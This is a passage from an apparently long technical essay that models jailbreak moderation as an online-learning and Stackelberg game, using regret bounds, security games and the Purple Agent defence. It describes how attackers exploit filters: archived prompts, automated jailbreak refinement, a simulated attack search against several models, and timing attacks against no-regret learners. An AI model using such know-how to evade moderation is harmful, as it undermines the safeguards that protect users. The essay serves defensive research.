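Over a million episodes, the schedule needs about 20 epochs, plus any added when an epoch ends early. If attackers remember seven earlier policies, 20 warm-ups take 140 episodes. Mini-batching with ten filters would make about 9,400 separate choices over the same million episodes. Because the opponent's rule never changes, the algorithm can keep using data from its first epochs, and its regret is of order √T.

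The result requires opponents who respond smoothly, which the filter's sharp threshold makes doubtful, as the previous section explained. It also requires that observations distinguish rival models within a few steps, and that rewards depend only on what the learner observes. Missed jailbreaks violate the last two requirements. Two models that differ only in how many undetected jailbreaks succeed predict the same data, so the moderator can't tell them apart. The harm from those jailbreaks is also missing from the moderator's measured loss.

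Arora extends the result to opponents whose memory fades gradually. Their state after each episode is γ times the old state plus 1 − γ times the effect of the latest policy, for some γ between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, the influence of an old policy halves about every 6.6 episodes. The theorem's warm-up lasts ln(2T)/(1 − γ) episodes, which is 66 days for a year of daily choices (T = 365). With γ = 0.99, old policies lose half their influence in 69 days, and a single warm-up takes 660 days.

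### A short memory that lasts forever

Policy regret compares the moderator with a single filter, but real moderators react to events. Liu and colleagues therefore let the comparator be a strategy, such as switching to a strict filter for three days after each breach. They call this measure repeated policy regret and show which restrictions are necessary for any algorithm to keep it sublinear.

The comparator must not change too quickly. If an opponent always places a coin on the side you are less likely to guess, you will be wrong at least half the time, while a comparator that can change its guess every round is always right. A comparator that follows one fixed rule can also always be right if it has a perfect memory, because it can count the rounds and look up the right answer for each. The comparator's memory must therefore be imperfect as well.

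Opponents must also have limited memory, but a short memory may not be enough. Liu and colleagues prove this with a variant of the prisoner's dilemma.

1. In round 1, the player cooperates or defects. The opponent secretly decides whether to copy or reverse that move.
2. In round 2, the opponent carries out its decision. It makes the decision knowing the player's probabilities, so it ends up defecting with a probability of at least one half.
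3. From round 3 on, the opponent repeats its own previous move.

With losses scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the player loses at least 0.375 a round on average. With the right first move, it would have lost at most 0.25 a round. The difference of 0.125 persists for the rest of the game, even though the opponent looks back only one round from round 3 on.

This doesn't contradict the theorem on mini-batching. Arora and colleagues define memory by how long the moderator's choices keep affecting its loss. Here the first choice still affects the loss in round 365, so by their definition the opponent has unlimited memory. The same is true of jailbreakers who start each morning from yesterday's best prompt, since that prompt can still reflect a weakness in last month's filter.

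To rule out such cases, Liu and colleagues require old events to have rapidly shrinking effects. Take two histories that agree on the last L rounds and differ before that. The probability of any move after one history, divided by its probability after the other, must lie between

$$1 - \gamma^{L+1} \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{1}{1 - \gamma^{L+1}}$$

for some γ below 1. A jailbreaker who would never resend a prompt once the filter had blocked it violates this for every γ, because the probability drops to zero.

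One of their algorithms, which minimises a simpler version of the regret, needs γ to be at most 1/8 in a two-player game. The condition also applies when L = 0, so it covers histories that have nothing in common. If attackers who choose between ciphers and role-play send ciphers half the time after one history, they must send them between 44% and 56% of the time after every other history, so they hardly react to the moderator.

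Another algorithm tolerates stronger reactions, but only if opponents change their strategy slowly and keep trying every move with some minimum probability. For the average excess to fall to ε, the number of rounds must be at least on the order of 1/ε⁴ times the total change in the opponents' and comparator's strategies. For an average excess of 0.1, that is on the order of 10,000 times the total change.

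### Archives, practice and changes of tactics

An archive of jailbreaks adds to m only if the moderator's past filters influenced which prompts people kept or influence which ones they now choose. An attacker who follows a fixed script of prompts collected before launch, as in the first section, is still oblivious.

*Do Anything Now* (2023) traced jailbreak prompts across online communities. The prompts usually appeared first on Reddit or Discord and reached websites an average of 23 days later. Some Discord users asked others not to share prompts publicly, to avoid detection. For someone who gets prompts from those websites, m is often at least 23 days. The bound on average excess depends on m/T, so an m of 23 days raises the time needed to bring the bound down to 0.1 from 21,000 years to about 69,000.

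A voting system can extend attackers' memory much further. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) simulates novices who choose prompts from the website JailbreakChat in proportion to their net votes. If an old prompt has 600 votes and a new one has 100, novices pick the old one 86% of the time, even if the moderator patched it months ago. Its votes reflect the filters that were running when people cast them. The simulation's experienced users follow prompts that are gaining votes quickly, so old filters affect their choices less. The votes were recorded in 2023, and nothing a detector blocks can change them, so a detector tested on this simulation faces oblivious attackers.

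Attackers who keep improving with practice violate the assumption that their behaviour settles after m rounds with the same filter. Suppose attackers need 100 days of practice on a filter to break it, and its daily loss is 0.05 before that and 0.5 afterwards. An eight-day trial would show a daily loss of 0.05 for every filter. Over a year, the total loss from using any single filter would be 100 × 0.05 + 265 × 0.5 = 137.5.

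If practice on one filter is useless against the others, a moderator who rotates ten filters gives attackers only about 37 days with each and loses about 18 in total. The moderator's policy regret is about −119, so practice can raise the comparator's loss far more than the moderator's. If practice carries over completely, every filter fails after day 100 and it makes no difference which one the moderator uses.

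The dangerous case is when attackers learn skills against a weak filter that they would never have learned against a strong one. An early choice then does lasting damage, as in the impossibility proof. The automated system described earlier makes this plausible, since it turned a less effective jailbreak into a universal one. A filter that lets partial successes through gives such a system something to improve.

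Suppose someone publishes a new method on 1 July and all attackers switch from ciphers to role-play, as they would have done under any filter. Mini-batching can handle this switch because it allows the loss functions to change arbitrarily from day to day. The algorithms for opponents who follow a fixed rule can't, because the rule itself changed. Arora lists opponents whose rule changes as an open problem.

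Even with mini-batching, the comparator is now weak, because a single filter may do badly for half the year. Arora and colleagues extend their theorem to comparators that change filters up to s times. With ten filters, m = 7 and s = 4, the number of rounds needed for an average excess of 0.1 rises from 7.6 million to about 290 million.

*Learning Safely Without Knowing the World* (2026) lets attackers remember everything, provided that the total effect of their reactions on the losses stays within the order of √T. This condition makes the problem much easier, because the moderator's past choices have little effect on what any filter would have lost. It also excludes some attackers with very short memories. The paper points out that a penalty for every change of filter requires a memory of only one round but can cause jumps in the losses that are too large to meet the condition.

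If the limit were exactly √T, the total effect over a year of daily choices could be at most about 19. A jailbreak that attackers found because of an earlier filter, and that raises the daily loss by 0.5, would reach that limit in 38 days.

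## The moderator as leader: commitment and Stackelberg regret

So far the moderator has picked a filter and then learned from what attackers did. A moderator can also pick a filter for the effect it will have on attackers who see it before they act. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game, after Heinrich von Stackelberg's 1934 model of competing firms. The leader, here the moderator, commits to a course of action. The follower, here an attacker, observes the commitment and chooses a best response, which is the action that gives the follower the highest expected payoff.

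### What a commitment can gain

The moderator can commit to a single filter, which is a pure commitment, or to the probabilities of drawing each filter, which is a mixed commitment. Under a mixed commitment, attackers know the probabilities but not which filter was drawn.

With the lenient filter from earlier sections, the moderator loses 0.02 in a quiet round and 0.60 under attack. With the strict filter, the moderator loses 0.20 in a quiet round and 0.65 under attack. As before, attackers gain 0.5 from attacking the lenient filter, lose 0.5 from attacking the strict one (perhaps because it gets them banned), and get nothing if they don't attack.

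| What attackers know when they decide | Moderator's best choice | Attackers' response | Loss per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the choice | Always lenient | Attack | 0.60 |
| Which filter is running | Always strict | Stay away | 0.20 |
| Only the probabilities | Strict 51% of the time | Stay away | 0.11 |

If attackers can't observe the choice, the moderator has no reason to use the strict filter, which loses more whether or not they attack. Attackers expect this, so they attack. A visible strict filter deters them, and so does the mixed commitment, because an attack then earns 0.49 × 0.5 − 0.51 × 0.5 = −0.01 on average. Under the mixed commitment, honest users meet the strict filter only about half the time. *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016) gives a textbook game with the same pattern, in which the leader's payoff rises from 1 without commitment to 2 with a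 pure commitment and almost 2.5 with a mixed one.

To find the best mixed commitment, the moderator considers the attackers' possible responses one at a time. Staying away is a best response for them if the strict filter's probability is at least one half, and the moderator's lowest loss in that range is 0.11, at exactly one half. Attacking is a best response if the probability is at most one half, and the lowest loss in that range is 0.60. The moderator therefore commits to one half, aiming to keep the attackers away. With more filters and more kinds of attack, finding the lowest loss for each response becomes a linear program, which computers solve quickly.

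At exactly one half, attackers are indifferent. *Pure or Unstable* (2026) explains that the usual solution concept, strong Stackelberg equilibrium, assumes they then do what is best for the leader, here the moderator. The paper also mentions a pessimistic alternative, the "lowest leader payoff". If indifferent attackers chose to attack, the moderator would lose about 0.63 instead of 0.11, so it should go slightly above one half.

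As with Hedge, the moderator must keep the draw hidden. If attackers could tell each day which filter was running, they would attack on the 49% of days when the lenient one ran, and the average loss would be about 0.40, twice the loss from using the strict filter every day. Conitzer points out that randomising among commitments that the follower can see never beats the best pure commitment.

The commitment has to be credible, and an announcement alone doesn't make it so. Once attackers stay away, the moderator could save 0.09 a round by quietly using the lenient filter all the time, and attackers who expect this will ignore the announcement and attack. Something has to hold the moderator to its promise, such as a long record that attackers can check.

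### Stackelberg regret

Stackelberg regret compares the moderator's total loss with that of the best fixed commitment, where attackers respond to that commitment in every round. Chen, Liu and Podimata (2020), in *Learning Strategy-Aware Linear Classifiers*, write it as

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell(\alpha_t, r_t(\alpha_t), y_t) - \min_{\alpha} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell(\alpha, r_t(\alpha), y_t)$$

where $\alpha_t$ is the filter in round $t$, $r_t(\alpha)$ is the input that arrives when filter $\alpha$ is in place, and $y_t$ is the input's true label. External regret would have $\ell(\alpha, r_t(\alpha_t), y_t)$ in the second sum.

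If attackers respond only to the current filter, Stackelberg regret equals policy regret, provided that both use the same set of alternatives. Adding mixed commitments to that set makes the standard harder to meet. In 1,000 rounds against the attackers in the table, a moderator who always uses the strict filter loses 200, the smallest loss possible with any single filter. The best mixed commitment loses about 110, so the moderator's Stackelberg regret is about 90.

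Commitment doesn't help against attackers who only want to hurt the moderator. In the game with ciphers and role-play, a pure commitment loses 1 a round, and the best mixed one loses 1/2, which is the minimax value. Conitzer shows that the best mixed commitment only achieves the minimax value in every zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, because it is by definition the mixture with the lowest worst-case loss. Offering rewards doesn't help either. *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers* (2024) lets the leader promise payments to the follower, but in matching pennies a leader who must commit to one side of the coin still gets −1, and one who may mix gets 0.

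Low external regret is therefore enough against such attackers, because Hedge guarantees an average loss close to the minimax value. With two filters and a year of daily rounds, Hedge's expected Stackelberg regret is at most about 11.

Chen, Liu and Podimata extend this beyond zero-sum games. They prove that Stackelberg regret can't exceed external regret if attackers always prefer the response that most increases the current filter's loss. Low external regret therefore ensures low Stackelberg regret in this case, but their verbal summary of the lemma states the converse, which the lemma doesn't prove. The two measures can diverge when attackers have costs and aims of their own.

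### A spam filter that looks worse than it is

Chen, Liu and Podimata prove that the two regrets can conflict even when nobody wants to harm the filter. In their example, each email has two numerical features, and its sender can move it a distance of at most 0.1 to get it delivered. The learner has two filters. The first, which we call the sum filter, accepts an email if its features add up to at least 1. The second, which we call the slope filter, accepts an email if its second feature is at most 0.25 more than half the first. There are four kinds of email.

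| Email | Share of traffic | Features | Under the sum filter | Under the slope filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 5% | 0.40, 0.50 | Altered, gets in | Altered, gets in |
| Spam | 15% | 0.60, 0.60 | Gets in as it is | Altered, gets in |
| Legitimate | 5% | 0.80, 0.90 | Gets in as it is | Refused |
| Legitimate | 75% | 0.65, 0.30 | Altered, gets in | Gets in as it is |

The sum filter lets in both kinds of spam and makes no other mistake, so its loss is 0.05 + 0.15 = 0.20. The slope filter lets in the same spam and also blocks the rarer kind of legitimate email, which is too far from the boundary for its sender to get it through, so its loss is higher, at 0.25.

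Judging from the logs, the opposite seems true. Suppose the learner uses the sum filter and then runs the slope filter over the emails that arrived. The slope filter would have refused all the spam, because nobody had altered the spam to get past it. Its only mistake would have been refusing the rarer legitimate email, so its loss on this log is 0.05.

Now suppose the learner uses the slope filter. It accepts the common legitimate email as is, so the sender doesn't change it, and the email's features add up to 0.95. The sum filter would have rejected that email and accepted the larger group of spam, so its loss on this log is 0.75 + 0.15 = 0.90.

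| | Emails written for the sum filter | Emails written for the slope filter |
|---|---|---|
| Sum filter's loss | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| Slope filter's loss | 0.05 | 0.25 |

A learner who uses the sum filter in every round has no Stackelberg regret, but its external regret is (0.20 − 0.05)T = 0.15T. If it uses the slope filter in every round, it has no external regret, but its Stackelberg regret is (0.25 − 0.20)T = 0.05T. If it uses the sum filter in a fraction $a$ of the rounds and the slope filter in the rest, its external regret is about $0.15aT$ and its Stackelberg regret is about $0.05(1-a)T$, so the learner can't make both regrets sublinear.

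The slope filter looks better on every log, so Hedge would end up using it almost all the time. The moderator loses only 0.05 a round from this mistake here, much less than with the lenient and strict filters. Most of the sum filter's bad score comes from honest senders, who would have changed their emails slightly if they had needed to. A moderator who tests a stricter chatbot filter on old traffic could make the same error, because honest users also rephrase a request after a refusal.

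### How GRINDER learns from altered emails

Chen, Liu and Podimata designed an algorithm called GRINDER to keep Stackelberg regret low when the learner can choose any linear classifier. In each round, the learner announces a classifier, the sender alters an email by at most a known distance δ, and the learner sees the altered email and its true label, but never the original email.

The learner can still work out what many other classifiers would have done. The original email lies within δ of the one that arrived, and anything else the sender might have sent lies within δ of the original, so every possible version lies within 2δ of the email that arrived. If a classifier's boundary is more than 2δ from that email, the classifier gives all these versions the same label, and the learner can compute whether that label would have been right.

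In the spam example, 2δ is 0.2. While the sum filter runs, this rule reveals the slope filter's decision on both kinds of legitimate email, or 80% of the traffic. While the slope filter runs, it reveals the sum filter's decision on only 5%. (GRINDER itself uses a slightly more cautious version of the rule.)

The algorithm repeats these steps.

1. Divide the space of classifiers into regions whose members have had the same estimated losses so far.
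2. Draw a region, favouring those with low estimated losses and large volumes but giving every region some chance. Announce a random classifier from it.
3. When the email arrives, split the regions again to separate the classifiers whose decisions the learner can infer from the rest.
4. Divide each inferred loss by the probability of being able to infer it, as EXP3 does with the losses it observes, and record zero for the rest.

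If $V$ is the volume of the whole space divided by that of the smallest region, the expected Stackelberg regret is at most on the order of

$$\sqrt{T \ln(TV) \ln V}$$

Suppose the smallest region takes up a millionth of the space. Leaving out the constant factor, the regret bound is about 19,500 for a million emails, or 0.02 per email. If the learner could change its classifier only once a day, the bound for a year would be about 315, and the maximum possible regret would be 365. The paper also proves that no algorithm can always do better than $\sqrt{T \ln V}/(9\sqrt{2})$, which is about 290 for a million emails.

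GRINDER isn't practical for a filter that reads text. It has to compute the volumes of its regions, and no known method does this quickly in general. Even with a fast method, GRINDER's running time can grow as $T^d$ for $d$ features, and language classifiers use thousands of features. In simulations with two features and 1,000 rounds, GRINDER did better than EXP3, and its results got worse when senders could alter their emails more.

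The feedback is also generous, since a moderator rarely learns the true label of a jailbreak that worked.

### Repeated security games

Researchers have studied commitment most closely in security games, where a defender has too few guards to cover every target. The defender commits to a probability of guarding each target, and the attacker sees these probabilities and picks the best target. The US Coast Guard, the Federal Air Marshals Service and the Los Angeles airport police have used algorithms based on this model. For a moderator, the targets could be kinds of jailbreak, and the guards could be a limited budget for expensive classifiers or human reviewers.

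The early algorithms required the defender to know the attacker's payoffs. Blum, Haghtalab and Procaccia (2014), in *Learning Optimal Commitment to Overcome Insecurity*, removed this requirement for a single attacker who attacks repeatedly. Their algorithm tries different probabilities and infers the attacker's priorities from which target the attacker chooses each time.

A service with many users faces many attackers. *Commitment Without Regrets* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2015) lets an adversary send a different attacker each round, chosen from $k$ types whose payoffs the defender knows. It compares the defender's total payoff with that of the best fixed mixed commitment against the same sequence of attackers, where each attacker responds to that commitment instead of repeating the attack they actually made. The difference was later named Stackelberg regret.

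There are infinitely many mixed commitments, so the defender can't run Hedge on all of them. Balcan, Blum and colleagues divide them into regions within which no attacker type changes its target. Within a region, the defender's payoff changes linearly with the probabilities, so some corner of the region is almost as good as any point inside it. The defender can therefore run Hedge on a finite list of corners.

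If the defender learns each attacker's type after the attack, it can calculate how that attacker would have responded to every other commitment. With $n$ targets, $k$ attacker types and $T$ rounds, the regret bound is then on the order of $\sqrt{T n^2 k \log(nk)}$. If the defender sees only which target was attacked, it has to estimate how common each type is, and the bound rises to the order of $T^{2/3} nk \log^{1/3}(nk)$. For five targets, three types and a million rounds, the two bounds are about 0.014 and 0.21 per round, leaving out constants. For a year of daily rounds, they are about 0.75 and 2.9 per round. The 2.9 bound is uninformative, because payoffs range from −1 to 1 and regret therefore can't exceed 2 per round.

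The defender must know the list of attacker types in advance. Balcan, Blum and colleagues prove this with an example in which the defender loses 1 unless its probability $p$ of guarding a certain target falls in the interval that suits the current attacker. The first attacker's interval is one half of the range from 0 to 1, and each later attacker's is one half of the one before. A coin toss decides which half, so the defender guesses wrong half the time and loses T/2 on average over T rounds. But any $p$ in the final interval lies in all the earlier ones, so the best fixed commitment loses nothing and the defender's regret is at least T/2.

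A jailbreaker with a new technique is a new type, and a moderator can't know its payoffs before it appears.

A later paper, *Learning in Structured Stackelberg Games* (Balcan, Fragkia and Harris, 2026), relaxes the model further by letting the defender see some context before each round, such as the field in which a customer uses an AI model. If an adversary chooses both the contexts and the attacker types, regret can grow linearly. The paper assumes instead that a fixed rule links context to type, and that the defender has a list of candidate rules that includes the right one.

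The Stackelberg-Littlestone dimension equals the lowest total regret a deterministic algorithm can guarantee. Suppose there are three contexts and three types, each type belongs to one context, and the defender gets 1 for preparing against the right type and 0 otherwise. In the first context, the defender can do no better than prepare for each type with probability 1/3, so it loses 2/3. In the second, two types remain, so it loses 1/2. By the third, it knows the right type. Its total regret is 7/6, however many rounds follow.

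The defender doesn't always need to identify the attacker. Balcan, Fragkia and Harris construct a game in which no algorithm can reliably learn which type of attacker comes next. But the same defence is best against the types that are hard to tell apart, so the defender can play optimally without learning anything. A moderator could ignore the difference between hobbyists and criminals if the same filter is best against both.

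*Online Learning in Stackelberg Security Games with Time-Varying Attack Intensities* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, August 2026) lets several attackers act at once. The number of attackers, their types and how many targets each one attacks can all change arbitrarily from round to round. The defender's regret is still of order √T, even if it sees only its total payoff for each round. The algorithm expresses the payoff of every candidate commitment in terms of a few basic payoffs, so each total provides some evidence about all the commitments. The defender and attackers still know each other's payoffs, and the attackers' numbers and types can depend on past rounds but not on the defender's current draw.

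| Work | Known in advance | Learned after each round | Stackelberg regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balcan, Blum and colleagues | Payoffs of every attacker type | Attacker's type | √T |
| Balcan, Blum and colleagues | Payoffs of every attacker type | Target attacked | T^(2/3) |
| Balcan, Fragkia and Harris | Payoffs, and a list of rules containing the right one | Attacker's type | Fixed total, if the dimension is finite |
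| Chen, Zhang and colleagues | Payoffs of every attacker type | Types and intensities, or only the total payoff | √T |

Even the total payoff is more than most moderators can observe, because it includes undetected harm.

### The Purple Agent

*Toward a Dynamic Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Framework for Agentic AI Defense* (Han and Zhu, 2025) applies the leader-follower model directly to jailbreaks. In this game, the defender accepts, rejects or redirects each prompt, and the attacker sees the response and writes the next one. A jailbreak gives the attacker 1 and the defender −1, and every other outcome gives both 0.

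These payoffs make the game zero-sum, so commitment can't improve on the minimax value. They also don't penalize refusals, so a defender that refused everything would get 0, the best possible payoff. The model therefore leaves out the moderator's main difficulty.

Han and Zhu's defence, the Purple Agent, simulates an attacker in order to block prompts before anyone sends them. It works as follows.

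1. The attacker's search generates a random prompt, finds the most similar prompt tried so far, and writes a new one between the two.
2. The Purple Agent blocks the new prompt if it is too similar to any on its list of dangerous prompts.
3. Otherwise the model answers. If the answer is a jailbreak, the prompt goes on the list.
4. If the answer is safe, the Purple Agent simulates several follow-up prompts and adds any that would have worked to the list.

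"Too similar" means within a distance of 0.35, or a cosine similarity of about 0.94, so the agent blocks only close variations.

Han and Zhu tested this on four language models, with five runs each. The table shows how many jailbreaks the stronger of their two simulated attackers achieved, on average, from 100 prompts. This attacker concentrates on lines of attack that have worked.

| Model | Without the Purple Agent | With it |
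|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 46.4 | 17.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 33.8 | 27.2 |
| Qwen-Plus | 31.0 | 18.0 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 36.0 | 23.4 |

With 200 prompts against DeepSeek-V3, jailbreaks fell from 79.0 to 39.4. The improvement for Llama is small compared with the variation between runs and could be chance. The attackers used the same kind of search that the Purple Agent simulates, so the tests don't show how well the defence would work against people or a different search method. Han and Zhu infer from the small number of blocks that it barely affects ordinary use, but they didn't test it on legitimate requests.

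They describe the defended system as reaching a "local ε-equilibrium". Let $v$ be 1 if the current conversation has produced a jailbreak and 0 if not, and let $\bar{v}$ be the average success rate of nearby prompts. The condition is

$$\bar{v} \le v + \varepsilon$$

For a conversation that is safe so far, this means a random nearby prompt succeeds with probability at most ε. If ten of 1,000 nearby prompts work, the condition holds with ε = 0.01, but a best-responding attacker who finds one of the ten will use it and succeed every time. The condition also covers only prompts near the current one, and a cipher or a translation may be far from it.

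Han and Zhu offer a two-dimensional map, not a proof, as evidence that the Purple Agent reaches this state with a small ε. On the map, successful jailbreaks form dense clusters without the defence and scattered points with it. About one prompt in five still succeeded in the 200-prompt test, so an attacker had plenty of reason to keep trying.

### Whether attackers see the filter

Commitment works only if attackers notice it. According to *Computing equilibria with partial commitment*, the usual justification for assuming they do is that an attacker can watch the defender repeatedly and learn the probabilities before acting. Podimata's (2025) survey, *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning*, acknowledges that people seldom have full information about the rules used to judge them.

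In many security games, it matters little whether the attacker can observe the defender's commitment. Conitzer cites a proof that, under a mild condition on how guards can cover targets, the defender's best commitment is also an equilibrium strategy when the attacker can't observe it. But the proof assumes that, whichever target the attacker chooses, the defender would rather have guarded it. The strict filter violates this assumption because it loses more than the lenient one even under attack. If attackers can't observe the moderator's commitment, the moderator's loss rises from 0.11 to 0.60.

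Attackers can partly observe deployed filters. Claude Fable 5's block notices let them estimate how strict its filter is, but a hidden restriction, like the one on AI development that the model launched with, can't deter people who don't know about it. Ideally, attackers would know that attacks are rarely worthwhile but not which ones would work, and every visible block gives them some information about both.

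Attackers also need time to observe the moderator's commitment. Balcan, Blum and colleagues suggest an algorithm that keeps the same commitment for about √T rounds on average, or 19 days in a year of daily rounds. The guarantee then holds even if the attackers' first reactions to a new commitment are wrong.

### Whether attackers respond exactly and only to today's filter

The best commitment usually leaves attackers almost indifferent, so their small errors can greatly increase the moderator's loss. Suppose the moderator picks a filter at random for each request and uses the strict one 51% of the time. Each attacker first sends 100 harmless requests that only the strict filter refuses, and attacks if it refuses fewer than 50. About 40% of attackers will get a misleading sample and attack. If harm rises in proportion to the number of attackers, the moderator's average loss is about 0.32 instead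 of 0.11.

Using the strict filter 60% of the time is much safer. Only about 2% of attackers get a misleading sample, and the average loss is about 0.14. The extra refusals add less than 0.02 to the loss, so the moderator should leave a margin whenever it doubts the attackers' precision.

A margin doesn't help against attackers who follow some other rule altogether. *Learning bounded rationality models of the adversary in repeated Stackelberg Security Games* criticises earlier models of human attackers for ignoring how people adapt after successes and failures. Someone whose jailbreak worked yesterday may try it again today even if the moderator has since made attacks unprofitable on average.

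Stackelberg regret also assumes that attackers care only about the current round. In *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents*, Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues (2022) study followers who accept a worse result now to mislead the leader's learning algorithm. The next section covers this behavior.

### How far attackers can alter an input

GRINDER requires the value of δ, the greatest distance a sender can move an email. In the spam example, with δ = 0.1, the sum filter loses 0.20 and the slope filter 0.25. If senders could move an email by only 0.04, the slope filter would stop all spam and lose 0.05, while the sum filter would lose 0.15. A learner that assumes the wrong δ may therefore choose the wrong filter, even if it correctly predicts every response under that δ.

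No such limit is known for jailbreaks. An attacker can turn a question into a story, a cipher or another language, and the new text may have almost nothing in common with the original. Podimata describes an alternative model that lists which inputs an attacker can turn into which others, instead of measuring distances. A moderator could list known tricks, but the list would leave out undiscovered ones.

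GRINDER also relies on the assumption that altered inputs keep their true labels, so that spam remains spam however its sender words it. The testers who built an exploit with the help of permitted requests to Claude Fable 5.1 got around this assumption, because the correct label for each request was "safe".

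## Attackers who exploit the moderator's learning rule

A moderator who runs Hedge or EXP3 commits, intentionally or not, to a fixed rule for responding to attacks. An attacker who knows the rule can work out how the moderator will react to each sequence of attacks, then choose the sequence with the best total result. *Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider, 2024) compares a learning algorithm to a menu of long-run outcomes, from which the learner's opponent picks the one it likes best.

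The theory treats all the attackers as a single planner who knows the payoffs and may accept poor results now to get better ones later.

### EXP3 turned against itself

In the earlier EXP3 example, the adversary of Arora and colleagues sets each filter's loss equal to EXP3's probability of choosing it. Because EXP3 divides each observed loss by that probability, it records a loss of 1 every time. A filter's recorded total is therefore the number of times EXP3 has used it, which is why EXP3 ends up choosing almost evenly.

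With ten filters and a year of daily rounds, EXP3 loses about 37. Each filter has an expected loss of 36.5 on the same log, so external regret is close to zero. A moderator who kept one filter all year would have lost only about 3, because the probability the adversary calculated for that filter would have shrunk exponentially. Policy regret is therefore about 34.

An adversary who can set any losses could do more damage by setting them all to 1. The example is still useful because each of the ten filters would have incurred little loss if kept, and EXP3's own rule prevents it from learning this.

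### Behaving well, then attacking

Real attackers can't set losses directly, but they can choose when to attack. Suppose the moderator has three filters with these losses per round.

| Filter | Moderator's loss, quiet round | Moderator's loss, attack | Attackers' gain from an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Middle | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Tight | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |

If attackers strike at a steady rate, the moderator's best choice is the loose filter when they attack in up to a quarter of rounds, the middle filter between a quarter and a half, and the tight filter above half. Attackers can gain 0.25 a round, or 250 over 1,000 rounds, by attacking in just under a quarter of rounds or just under half. The gain per round is their Stackelberg value, with the attackers now as leader and the moderator as follower.

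They can do better by waiting. Assume for simplicity that the moderator always uses the filter with the lowest total loss so far.

| Rounds | Attackers | Filter in use | Attackers' gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–500 | Stay quiet | Loose | 0 |
| 501–667 | Attack every round | Loose | 167 |
| 668–1,000 | Attack every round | Middle | 167 |

The attackers gain about 333 instead of 250. In the last third of the game every round is an attack, so the moderator should use the tight filter. But its totals still include 500 quiet rounds, which make the middle filter look better until the very end. Hedge, which reacts more gradually, would give the attackers about 300.

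The moderator loses 300, and the middle and tight filters would each lose 300 on the same log. External regret is zero, and the log contains no evidence that the attackers planned the quiet period.

Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, proved that this weakness affects a whole class of algorithms, called mean-based learners. A learner is mean-based if, whenever one filter's total loss exceeds another's by more than $\gamma T$, it picks the worse filter with probability at most $\gamma$, where $\gamma$ tends to zero as $T$ grows. Hedge and the usual versions of EXP3 are mean-based. In the paper's example, the planner's Stackelberg value is 0, but it earns about 1 a round by playing one action for the first half of the game and the other for the second half.

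Attackers benefit from waiting only if they are patient. Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues, discussed in the previous section, study agents who value later rewards less. If the attackers in our example value a success 1% less for every round of delay, the waiting plan is worth about 0.6 to them at the start, compared with about 25 for steady attacks.

Waiting for the filter to loosen also requires coordination. A thousand unconnected jailbreakers are unlikely to hold off for months, because each would do better by attacking while the others wait. The plan is more realistic for one organised group that produces most of the attacks the moderator sees. I would worry more about a moderator whose rule loosens the filter automatically after every quiet spell than about patient hobbyists.

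### Swap regret

Swap regret measures the mistake that external regret missed. It asks how much the moderator would have saved by replacing each filter with another wherever it used that filter:

$$\text{Swap regret} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_t(x_t) - \min_{\pi} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_t(\pi(x_t))$$

Here $\pi$ is a rule that assigns a replacement to every filter, possibly the filter itself. External regret allows only rules that replace every filter with the same one. In the example, using the tight filter wherever the moderator used the middle one would have lowered the loss by 0.1 in each of 333 rounds, so swap regret is about 33.

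Deng and colleagues show that, under a mild condition, the planner can get roughly its Stackelberg value against any no-regret learner by playing its best fixed mixed strategy. If the learner has low swap regret, the planner can't get noticeably more. The same limit holds for every no-regret learner in zero-sum games.

It also holds when the learner has only two options, because low external regret then implies low swap regret. Swap regret adds only one replacement rule to "always A" and "always B", which is to exchange the two filters, and exchanging them saves as much as the other two rules combined. If we remove the middle filter from the example, attackers gain about 300 whether they attack 30% of the time throughout or stay quiet for 700 rounds and then attack.

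Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, proves that the planner's gain above its Stackelberg value is at most a constant times the learner's swap regret. In our game the planner is the attackers and the learner is the moderator. The constant is 2.5, because each extra 0.01 of regret per round lets attackers raise their attack rate against the middle filter from 50% to 55%, which gains them 0.025 per round. Multiplying the moderator's swap regret of 33.3 by 2.5 gives 83, which is what the attackers gained by waiting.

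Low swap regret is both sufficient and necessary to guarantee that a planner can't gain substantially more than its Stackelberg value. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) shows that a planner can exceed that value substantially in some game against any learner without low swap regret. The proof builds the game to suit the learner, often with many actions for the planner, so a moderator without low swap regret may still be safe in its own game.

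### What low swap regret costs

Hartline describes a standard way to turn Hedge into an algorithm with low swap regret.

1. Run a separate copy of Hedge for each filter.
2. In each round, let every copy propose probabilities for all the filters.
3. Find probabilities that reproduce themselves when the moderator first uses them to draw a copy and then draws a filter from that copy's proposal. For example, if A's copy proposes A 90% of the time and B's copy proposes A 30% of the time, the answer is to use A 75% of the time.
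4. Draw a filter with these probabilities. Afterwards, give each copy the round's losses multiplied by the probability of its own filter.

Each copy learns mostly from rounds when its own filter was likely to run. In our example, the middle filter's copy would learn mainly from attacks, so the 500 quiet rounds would no longer hide the tight filter's advantage.

With full feedback, Hartline's bounds on average regret are $2\sqrt{\ln N / T}$ for external regret, which is looser than the bound given earlier for Hedge, and $2\sqrt{N \ln N / T}$ for swap regret. For ten filters, the swap regret bound falls to 0.1 after about 9,200 rounds, compared with 920 for external regret, or 25 years compared with two and a half if the moderator chooses a filter once a day. Under bandit feedback, the known bounds require on the order of $N^2 \ln N / \varepsilon^2$ rounds for an average swap regret of $\varepsilon$.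 For ten filters and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, that is about 23,000 rounds, ignoring constant factors.

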